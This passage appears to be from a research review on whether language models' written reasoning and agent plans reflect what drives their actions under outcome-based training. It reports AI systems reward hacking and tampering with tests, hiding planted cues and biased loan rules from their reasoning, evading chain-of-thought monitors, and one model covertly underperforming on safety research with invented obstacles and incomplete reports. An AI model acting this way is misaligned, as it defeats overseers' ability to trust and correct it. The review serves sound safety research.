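For a selected attempt, PACT first sets any negative advantage on the plan's tokens to zero and leaves positive advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, so in the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, a selected attempt with reward 0 would get an advantage of 0 on its plan and −0.5 on its action and the rest of its reasoning. The plan can still become less likely as a side effect, since every token's probability depends on the same network weights.

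PACT then repairs the action. It copies the failed response with its reasoning unchanged, replaces the wrong action with the reference action, and trains the model to prefer the corrected version, comparing only the action tokens. In the formula above, the repair raises P(action | task, plan) for the right action without directly changing P(plan | task). It also indicates what the agent should have done, which the negative update on the losing attempt did not. For phone agents, the whole procedure added about 2% to training time.

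### Success and consistency can part

Cai and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3.5-9B from the same supervised starting point to see which parts of PACT mattered. They tested the models on 116 phone tasks in AndroidWorld and, after separate training for desktop computers, on 369 tasks in OSWorld. They measured consistency, the share of actions that matched the stated plan, on 8,444 recorded phone screens from AndroidControl. The "High" setting gives the agent only the overall goal, and the "Low" setting adds an instruction for the current step.

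| Training | AndroidWorld success | OSWorld success | Consistency, High | Consistency, Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.34% | 40.92% | 83.71% | 86.39% |
| GRPO, repairing wrong actions whatever the plan | 61.21% | 41.19% | 80.04% | 78.47% |
| GRPO, repairing only selected attempts | 62.93% | 42.55% | 86.43% | 88.14% |
| PACT: selected repair and plan protection | 68.97% | 44.17% | 89.74% | 87.56% |

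The second row is the most informative for anyone who reads plans. Repairing wrong actions without checking the plan solved one more AndroidWorld task than plain GRPO, but consistency fell by almost 4 points on High and 8 on Low, so the plans became a worse guide to what the agent would do. This is probably because many of the repaired attempts had wrong plans. Putting the right action after reasoning that points to a different one trains the model to act against its own reasoning.

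Both measures rose with selection, and plan protection brought most of the further gain in task success. PACT solved 80 AndroidWorld tasks against 70 for plain GRPO, and 163 OSWorld tasks against 151. The differences are small and compare single trained models, so chance could account for part of them. But the four versions ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, which makes a real effect more likely.

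The rise in consistency from 83.71% to 89.74% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring rule skips any response in which it can't find a stated action. On High, it skipped 592 of PACT's responses and only 226 of plain GRPO's. As a share of all 8,444 screens, consistent responses rise from 81.5% to 83.4%, or about 2 points instead of 6. By this count, PACT is still first on High, as Cai and colleagues note, but on Low it is slightly behind plain GRPO, at 84.7% against 85.1%. The rule searches for keywords, so it may have skipped plans that a person would understand. But if the skipped responses contain no clear plan, a reviewer has nothing to object to, as with agent D's vague plan.

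PACT also improved single actions much less than the AndroidWorld result would suggest. On High it corrected 631 of plain GRPO's mistakes and introduced 553 new ones, a net gain of 78 screens. On Low it introduced 26 more mistakes than it corrected. Cai and colleagues attribute the larger gain on whole tasks to compounding errors, since each action changes the screen the agent sees next. On High, PACT kept 89.5% of the actions that plain GRPO already got right, compared with 86.3% for the version with selected repair alone.

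### What the follow-up tests add

In a follow-up test, Cai and colleagues took 23 screens on which the plain GRPO model had written a valid plan but then launched an app instead. They gave each model that reasoning verbatim and had it generate only the action. PACT and the version with selected repair took the right action on all 23 screens, and the version that repaired every wrong action did so on 22. Plain GRPO was right on 13, after failing on all 23 the first time. Both runs used deterministic decoding, so some of the original errors probably depended on details of how the model received its text.

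This test shows that repair teaches a model to carry out a good plan it is given. It doesn't show that the plan causes the model's actions, because nobody swapped in a different plan, and a model that had only learned the right action for each screen would score just as well.

A second test compared PACT with selected repair alone, which lacks plan protection, on 30 other screens where the plain GRPO model had a valid plan and a wrong action. This time each model wrote its own reasoning. PACT wrote a correct plan on 23 screens and selected repair alone on 19. The plan and action were both correct and agreed with each other on 19 screens for PACT and 13 for selected repair alone. On 24 screens both models acted as their plans stated, but PACT's plan was correct on 18 of those and the other model's on only 13. In one case a pop-up covered the search field of a shopping app. Selected repair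 alone planned to type into the field and did so, while PACT planned to close the pop-up first and did that. The authors assigned the labels themselves, and the set of screens was small and chosen because plain GRPO had failed on them.

### How far the method reaches

A plan in PACT covers one action on one screen. The four-step plan for the invoice bug could span dozens of actions, and PACT's selection program would reject most such plans as ambiguous. The method also depends on the annotated reference action. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses plans the agent leaves implicit, and that a different but equally good action may fall outside the selection rule. The invoice bug has no reference action for each step, only a test suite at the end.

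The baseline also uses a milder outcome reward than the one used to train coding agents. Cai and colleagues score each action against its reference, with partial credit for the right type of action or a near miss, so the model gets feedback at every step. With one score for a whole task, credit would be spread over far more text, and a program could not easily identify which failed attempts contained a good plan. They also do not report consistency for the supervised model from which all four versions started. Their results show that PACT follows its plans more closely than plain GRPO by their measure, but not whether GRPO created the gap or the supervised model already had it.

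PACT's special treatment applies only to failures. When an agent writes a wrong plan and then takes the right action, ordinary GRPO rewards the whole response, including the wrong plan. If a test suite replaced the reference actions, agent B's attempt would also count as a success and get no special treatment.

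## Whether written reasoning comes to determine the answer

An outcome reward does not require the answer to come from the written reasoning, so several groups have measured how the link between the two changes during training. Most studied question answering, because a program can grade the answer and an experimenter can easily cut, swap or rewrite the reasoning before it.

### Cutting the reasoning short

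Yu and colleagues used two scores. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures causal use. They cut the chain of thought off after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and note p_k, the probability that it gives the answer it originally reached. With all T tokens of reasoning in place, that probability is p_T. The score is the average gap between the two over every possible cut:

CIR = (1/T) × sum over k from 1 to T of JS(p_k, p_T)

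JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here covers two outcomes, the original answer or something else, and the divergence is zero when p_k equals p_T.

A low CIR can mean that the reasoning had no influence on the answer, or that its influence came early. Suppose a model gives its answer with probability 0.9 after its full reasoning. If the probability is already 0.9 after the first word, CIR is zero, and the rest of the text made no difference. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms). If the jump comes after the first tenth, and the model spends the rest checking its work, CIR is about 0.05, even though the reasoning changed the probability by the same amount.

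Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether somebody else could follow the text. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and hand the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which acts as a verifier. The verifier works out an answer twice, once with the question in front of it and once without:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Here q is the question, t′ is the reasoning with the answer removed, and ŷ is the verifier's answer. If the reasoning is clear and complete, seeing the question should not affect the verifier's answer. Yu and colleagues call the score permissive because a chain of thought can skip steps and still pass. The formula also doesn't compare the verifier's answer with the model's own, so reasoning that clearly leads to a perimeter of 30 cm scores 1 even if the model then answers 31.

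### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no previous training of this kind, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles such as rotating a matrix, counting letters or solving a small Sudoku. They chose tasks on which the model's initial accuracy was neither perfect nor near zero. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples with an outcome reward, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

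CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Each score held steady or rose on a little over half of the tasks, so outcome rewards don't always break the link, but they don't reliably build it either. Tasks that began with a higher score tended to end with one. The rank correlation between starting and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR, where 1 would mean that the order of the tasks did not change.

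Where the scores collapsed, the written reasoning also deteriorated. On matrix puzzles, the model got better at the task while its reasoning shrank to a general plan that restated the required operations without carrying any of them out. A Llama model of similar size, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

CIR alone can't distinguish unused reasoning from reasoning that settled the answer early, but a control experiment helps. Yu and colleagues trained the same model again on the same tasks with a prompt to answer immediately. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the version trained to reason finished about 5 points behind the version that answered directly, but on the remaining tasks it finished 18 points ahead. The models had evidently learned the first group of tasks without needing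 the reasoning.

SR and CIR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but hardly at all with gains in CIR (0.17, which could easily be chance). A model that learned a task well usually also explained it more clearly, but it did not necessarily rely more on its explanation.

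Results were more hopeful in competition mathematics, where training raised accuracy on the hardest level of a standard problem set from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the argument that a model keeps using its written reasoning when it can't do the task without it. Model size also seems to matter, though less predictably. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had low scores on most tasks, while a 7-billion-parameter model more often had clearer reasoning, even on some tasks where its CIR stayed near zero. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

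### Two repairs

Reasoning may fade even where it could be useful. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had ended close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write worked solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning in these solutions, without the answers, and then ran the same outcome-based training as before.

| Worked solutions used first | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
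|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% with no worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The reward was identical in every row of the table, so the difference came from the model's starting habits. Reasoning could help a great deal on these tasks, but without worked solutions the model answered directly because it couldn't yet write useful reasoning, and the outcome reward didn't change that.

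The other repair changes the reward. Yu and colleagues added each attempt's SR, or in separate runs its CIR, to the outcome reward, and the best setting weighted the two parts equally. To save computation, they calculated CIR from ten cuts instead of a cut at every token. Rewarding either score also raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. Three more runs with a slightly lower weight on CIR also ended with about the same accuracy as ordinary training, though they improved more slowly at first. They did not repeat the SR runs because calls to the verifier were too expensive.

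A model could earn the SR reward just by copying the question into its reasoning, because the verifier would then have the question both times. To check for this, Yu and colleagues scored the same texts again with SR−, a stricter version that first deletes any paraphrase of the question. The improvement remained, which is decent evidence that copying doesn't explain it. Rewarding one score also raised the other, which is stronger evidence, since a trick aimed at the verifier would have no obvious effect on CIR.

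But neither score is a good measure of disclosure. If a model takes its answer from a hint and then writes a derivation that reaches that answer, the verifier can still follow the derivation. CIR could also be high if the model settles on its answer only as it writes.

### Catching a planted hint

In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic) and *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December) used planted hints to track disclosure during training. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), both found that early in outcome-based training, the chain of thought became a better guide to what was driving the answer, and that this improvement levelled off or partly reversed with longer training. Both papers studied 2025 models, which are several generations behind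 the current ones.

The early rise counts against the most pessimistic reading of the equal-reward argument, since the models disclosed more for a while even though the reward did not encourage it. Xiong and colleagues investigated where this "free gift" comes from.

Xiong and colleagues scored monitorability with a measure from the OpenAI study. A second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers it catches multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores zero, because it clears none. They excluded tests in which the hint changed fewer than 5% of the answers.

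The experiments started with two small models that could already write long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Copies of each were trained for 800 steps on different kinds of problem, with rewards only for accuracy and format. The instruction-following data consists of requests with checkable constraints. The table gives the gain in monitorability, averaged over both models, on tests from science, code and general knowledge.

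| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early with every kind of data, but part of the difference between the early and late gains is probably due to how they were calculated. The early gain is the best score within the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to beat a single one even if nothing has changed. The late gain is measured from that best score.

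The differences between kinds of training data are harder to explain away. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its monitorability on science questions and lowered it much more on code. Adding instruction-following data at the end of training raised monitorability in both models. After 600 steps on all the other data and 600 on instruction following alone, peak monitorability was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the distilled model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for versions trained without instruction following. Those versions had only 800 steps, so the extra training may account for some of the gain. Xiong and colleagues suspect that practice in meeting explicit constraints makes a model's output match its reasoning more closely. Better instruction following doesn't itself explain the gain, because skill at it was barely related to monitorability. Skill at mathematics, code or science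 wasn't consistently related to monitorability either.

### What the gains consist of

Xiong and colleagues then looked for changes inside the models that accompanied the gains. In most tests, monitorability was higher at points in training where the model's output had lower entropy, meaning its word choices were more predictable. On medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability reached −0.82 for the distilled model. The model may have settled on a narrower set of reasoning patterns that are easier to read.

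They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier parts of the text. Higher monitorability was associated with more attention from both the reasoning and the answer to the original prompt, and with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. If the monitor's job is to spot the influence of a hint in the prompt, a model that attends heavily to the prompt will do well, whether or not its answer depends on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could produce a "false sense of monitorability".

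However, attention is only indirect evidence of influence, and a more direct experiment partly contradicts the warning. Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, versions that scored high on monitorability also tended to follow the altered conclusion. For the distilled model, the relationship held in mathematics but varied elsewhere. The safest reading is that disclosure can improve without the reasoning having more influence on the answer, and that in some models both improve together.

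Training the distilled model on mathematics problems that it had solved in at least half of 16 tries gave an average monitorability of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for problems it usually failed. Harder test questions also made reasoning less revealing. This does not contradict the claim that difficult tasks force a model to think out loud, because that claim applies to tasks that the model can solve by writing. When the model cannot solve a question even by writing, the hint is its only route to the answer, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that it then uses the hint without spelling out any steps. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered monitorability, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192, while performance improved slightly.

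Disclosure can also decline from the start. In one experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems without hints and periodically tested it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. As training went on, when the model followed a hint, it became less and less likely to mention it. Its reward had never depended on a hint, so this decline is a side effect of plain outcome-based training. The equal-reward argument allows for this kind of drift.

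The study's remedy, called CoT Gradient, left the reward unchanged but let only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to the weight update. A correct answer therefore no longer strengthens paths that run straight from the question to the answer. Accuracy without hints matched ordinary training. The model followed wrong hints about as often as before, but its reasoning now reflected the hint in around 90% of those cases. An arithmetic experiment, in which the researchers altered a hint either in the question or in the model's reasoning, confirmed that the method changed more than the wording of the reasoning. Under ordinary training, the answer increasingly depended on the hint in the question. With CoT Gradient, it depended about as much or more on the copy in the reasoning.

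### Better reasoning that matters less

A study of image rating separates the quality of a model's reasoning from the model's reliance on it more cleanly than any of the work on text. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, trained models to look at a picture, describe its technical quality, and then score it. The reward depended only on how well the scores agreed with average human ratings. They then replaced the description before the model gave its score, with either the description of a different picture or meaningless filler of the same length. The table shows how closely the models' ranking of the pictures matched the human ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

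| Model | Its own description | Another picture's description | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Before training, a wrong description eliminated the models' accuracy. After training, it had little effect on the smaller model and an intermediate effect on the larger one. But the descriptions had improved. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained 7B model the trained version's descriptions of the same pictures, its agreement with human ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

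As the filler column shows, every model did about as well with filler as with its own description, including the untrained models that a wrong description misled badly. Deleting the text can therefore be a misleading test of causal use. It would have suggested that the description had no influence on the untrained models, although swapping in a wrong one showed that it had a lot.

The trained models may not have become worse in a way that should worry users, since a rater who can see the picture should ignore a description of some other picture. But users can no longer correct them through the text, because editing the trained 7B model's description hardly changes the score it gives. Rating a picture is also almost purely perceptual and leaves little to work out in writing, so these models had less use for their reasoning than a model solving equations would have.

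### What developers reported in 2026

The experiments so far used small open models. Most of the evidence about the largest models comes from their developers' reports, which became much less reassuring during 2026.

Earlier in the year OpenAI began publishing a score for controllability, which is how often a model can shape its chain of thought when told to. A typical test asks it to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A model that can't do this would presumably also struggle to hide a plan in its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time at reasoning lengths of 10,000 characters, a result OpenAI called encouraging. An accompanying study of more than 13 models found that outcome-based training cut controllability more than tenfold, which suggests that this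 training made it harder for models to disguise their reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, followed instructions to modify its chain of thought much more often than earlier models. It did so in 60.9% of cases on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, according to system card figures reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 isn't comparable because it came from much longer reasoning, which is harder to control.

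Astra's monitorability also fell. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "a substantial decrease" from previous models, with lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the card as defining the decrease to mean that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, which this report counts as worse disclosure.

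OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors, but says the evidence comes largely from tests that instruct the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, likewise reports that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. OpenAI also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

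However, the card's standard tests, which give Astra no reason to hide anything, are among those that show a decrease. "Little reasoning" may also include cases with none. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only commands and no chain of thought, so there was no reasoning to monitor.

This evidence doesn't show that outcome rewards caused the decline, because each new model differs from the last in many ways at once. According to the Russian edition of Inc., an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra links falling transparency to growing capability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing costs. One architectural change is Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token (Fortune, 2026). A network built this way can do more sequential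 work without writing anything down, so fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning, and the argument from necessity covers fewer cases. The safety researchers Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

In the same OpenAI study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor in some tests, so the study cautions against treating controllability as evasion. But in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety overview for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that the model evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. According to the overview, both new models also omit known obstacles more often when they report on their work. Thezvi thinks monitoring the chain of thought has lost its value where it matters most or soon will, though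 monitors that also read the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

### From answers to plans

An agent's plan precedes its actions, much as the chain of thought precedes the answer in these experiments. The finding most likely to carry over to agents is that outcome rewards preserve good habits more dependably than they create them. An agent that already writes usable plans has some chance of continuing to do so through training, but one that starts with vague plans may pass the tests without relying on them. Two worked solutions changed the outcome for a small model, which suggests that a few well-chosen examples of planned work could matter for agents too, though none of these studies tested this.

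An answer usually follows its reasoning immediately, but in the invoice example, dozens of commands and their output may separate the plan from the final edit. Each new output can give the agent another reason to depart from the plan, so the plan could determine the first command and have no influence on the fortieth. Measuring this would require changing the plan, rerunning the whole attempt, and comparing the actions step by step, which takes far more work than asking a model for its answer early.

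The two scores of Yu and colleagues would also be misleading for some of the agents described earlier. The agent that always edits the function its plan doesn't name could score as high on CIR as one that follows its plan. Agent B, which says it will trace the cause and then takes the shortcut, would score well on a version of SR for plans, because a verifier reading the plan would name the same intended action with or without the bug report, and the formula doesn't include what B did next.

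It is hard to check whether a model discloses the cause of its behaviour when researchers didn't plant that cause. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, recounts an example from OpenAI's alignment research blog. On safety research tasks, OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

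The researchers then built matched coding tasks that differed only in whether they were described as safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden checklist under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, sees no evidence of strategy in this and thinks a simpler explanation is that the model judges such tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. Either way, an agent can follow its plan perfectly even if the plan lists an unnecessary prerequisite and omits the reason for it. The researchers caught the problem by watching what Astra did and comparing how much work it finished.

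## Shortcuts the model does not mention

The cause of Astra's poor work on safety research was uncertain because nobody had introduced it deliberately. When researchers build a shortcut into the training task, they can count how many of the attempts that use it also mention it.

### Two rules learned in silence

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a deliberately faulty reward to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. Nine in ten training prompts contained a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the model earned its reward by choosing that option. The other prompts had no cue, and it earned the reward by answering correctly. Real training data can have similar faults, for instance when labelling errors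 follow some surface feature of the question.

The design comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which also showed that models can exploit a flawed reward without a monitor noticing. To check whether a cue determined an answer, Turpin and colleagues asked the same question with the cue pointing to two different options. They counted the cue as the cause if the answer followed it both times. A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judged whether the reasoning made clear that the cue had decided the answer, so a passing mention did not count as disclosure.

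Before training, the model followed the cues about 10% of the time. After training, it followed them more than 99% of the time but disclosed the cue in only 11% of those cases, up from 8%. So 88% of its answers after training used a shortcut that its reasoning did not mention.

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study from 2025, put Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the role of a loan officer. The model read a short description of an applicant, wrote an analysis and recommended approval or rejection. It was instructed to judge whether the applicant would repay, but it was rewarded for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. It learned this rule within about 150 training steps, and its recommendations for 2,000 new applicants matched the rule 99.5% of the time. Its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses,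 hardly more than before training, and mostly in a summary of the applicant's details.

The researchers then gave the trained model two applicant descriptions that differed only in nationality. Both applicants spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian but wrote that the American's risk of default was relatively high.

Another test suggests that the model's written reasoning mostly determined its recommendations, rather than being made up afterwards to justify them. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, kept the reasoning fixed, switched the nationality in the prompt, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The reasoning therefore had causal use, but it lacked disclosure, because it didn't mention that nationality had determined its slant.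 Someone reading a single rejection would find an ordinary argument about income and expenses, and would have to compare many decisions to notice the pattern.

### How often ordinary rewards teach shortcuts

In both experiments, following the planted rule was the only reliable way to score. Most training tasks also reward honest work, and the evidence that outcome rewards teach shortcuts on those tasks is less consistent.

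In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle in which they had to combine a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could tamper with the puzzle or the test that checked it. The training reward depended only on whether the test passed. The researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle, but did not use the result in training. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if it passed the test but failed this check.

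Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained this way never adopted the shortcut and got better at the puzzle instead. The results were different when supervised fine-tuning came first, as it often does in practice. For the fine-tuning data, they had a stronger model, o4-mini, write 16,000 example solutions and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the test. This filter has the same weakness as the reward, so it also kept the examples in which o4-mini had cheated, about 1.2% of the set, or fewer than 200.

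After fine-tuning on this set, two of the models that had resisted the shortcut, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, learned it during outcome-based training and used it in more than 96% of attempts in the final evaluation. As shortcuts became more common, honest solutions declined, and some models stopped using correct methods they had already been using. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of shortcut use stayed near zero, and the rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

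When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the same training on Qwen2.5-7B, shortcuts stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any version. The model could therefore learn the honest method under that reward, and fewer than 200 cheating examples had been enough to steer it away from that method. The habit also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where a monitor judged 3% of this model's passing solutions to be tailored to the visible tests before any training and 38% afterwards.

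Comparisons of finished models are less controlled but cover more realistic work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data or searching logs, in which the agent could do the work or take a shortcut, for example by using information meant for the grader. Thaman applied fixed rules to the log of the agent's actions to detect shortcuts. The most useful comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from example texts, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

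| Tasks | DeepSeek-V3, shortcut rate | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log searches | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up programs | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Rebuilding data from several files | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| All standard tasks | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Harder versions | 3.9% | 22.3% |

Thaman gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1–2.6% for V3's overall rate and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero's, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Thaman acknowledges that the models differ in all their training after pretraining, of which reinforcement learning is only a part. The rates for individual task families also need caution. The paper describes ten instances of six steps per family for each model. One shortcut in sixty steps would be 1.7%, so rates as low as 0.4% can't be simple proportions of that sample.

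Thaman sees the same trend in models from three other companies. OpenAI's rates run from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. The Anthropic comparison is weaker. It treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) as closer to a pure reinforcement-learning model than its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0%), which may simply have had better training against shortcuts. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 reached 1.8% on the harder versions, where honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Thaman attributes this to shortcuts becoming attractive when honest work gets long. Agent A's case is similar, since its honest method failed too often to compete.

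Testing one model before and after training avoids the problem of comparing different models. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable rewards made gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, take shortcuts more often. Its shortcut rate rose from 3% to 38% on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, but only slightly on two other tests.

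The evidence from science questions is harder to connect to training. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 2.2% of answers to easy problems, 28.3% of answers to competition problems and 37.4% of answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They offer reinforcement learning only as a possible cause. If newer versions of a model had more outcome-based training, and more of it always meant more shortcuts, the share of shortcuts should have risen with each version, but it mostly fell. It went from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

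### Shortcuts explained in the open

Unlike the cue and loan models, other models often explain their shortcuts. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes where they took a shortcut. One agent wrote that a folder beside the logs probably held precomputed summaries, and that checking it first would be faster than scanning the logs. Another noted which fields the checker looked for and wrote that, given the time limit, it would make up plausible values for them.

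These agents described the shortcut as a sensible way to save time and did not call it cheating. Their reasoning still disclosed it, so a reader who knew the task could see what was about to happen and object. A monitor that searched for expressions of guilt or intent to deceive might miss it. Any monitor that read only the reasoning would miss the other 28% of episodes, although Thaman's rules detected them in the log.

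Because those rules ignore the reasoning, the 72% is a reasonable estimate of how often these models disclose the shortcuts that the rules can detect. Ren and colleagues' results don't allow a similar estimate, because their automatic judge reads the written solution and so finds a shortcut most easily when the solution shows it. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but a human expert calculated that the number was 23² × 1867. A written solution can therefore report work that never took place, and a reader can't tell without repeating the work.

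### What decides whether the text mentions it

The argument that models write out what they can't do in one step explains part of the difference. Choosing the option a professor favours, or rejecting an applicant for being American, takes a single step, but exploiting a multi-step task requires exploring files, working out what the checker examines, and producing something that passes. *Do models say what they learn?* cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which reasoning models that learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks typically described these strategies in their reasoning.

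This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by giving one model both kinds of shortcut under the same reward. It may also stop applying as training continues, because a model that needed reasoning to discover a shortcut may be able to repeat it without reasoning. In *Countdown-Code*, the model that had seen the cheating examples settled on one way of disabling the test. Khalifa and colleagues don't report whether its reasoning mentioned this.

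Disclosure can also lower reward, but the cue and loan experiments show that models can stay silent even when disclosure would not. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning, so training did not favour openness, just as it did not favour agent C over agent B. The loan model may have learned to avoid mentioning nationality in earlier training, since developers teach chat models not to justify decisions by it. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned nearly all of them but seldom gave the attribute as its reason, even for education or occupation, which a loan officer could cite without embarrassment. The main exception was positive net income, which a loan officer would mention anyway.

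Penalizing what a model writes gives it a reason not to disclose shortcuts. Ren and colleagues worried that forbidding shortcuts might also lead models to hide them, so their instructions let the models abstain. The strictest version also asked the models to state their planned derivation first and to mark each key step as derived or guessed. It cut the share of answers with shortcuts from 22.3% to 6.9% on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In physics, where few correct answers had come from shortcuts, the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell from 26.7% to 20.9%, so the instruction also discouraged some honest solutions.

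A penalty can also target the model's actions instead of its text. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward whenever a model passed the test without solving the puzzle. In their setup this always involved changing a file, which a program can detect by comparing the files before and after. The largest penalties worked best, and all of them brought shortcuts below 20% while honest solutions kept improving. Under such a penalty, a model that hides its tampering loses as much reward as one that announces it.

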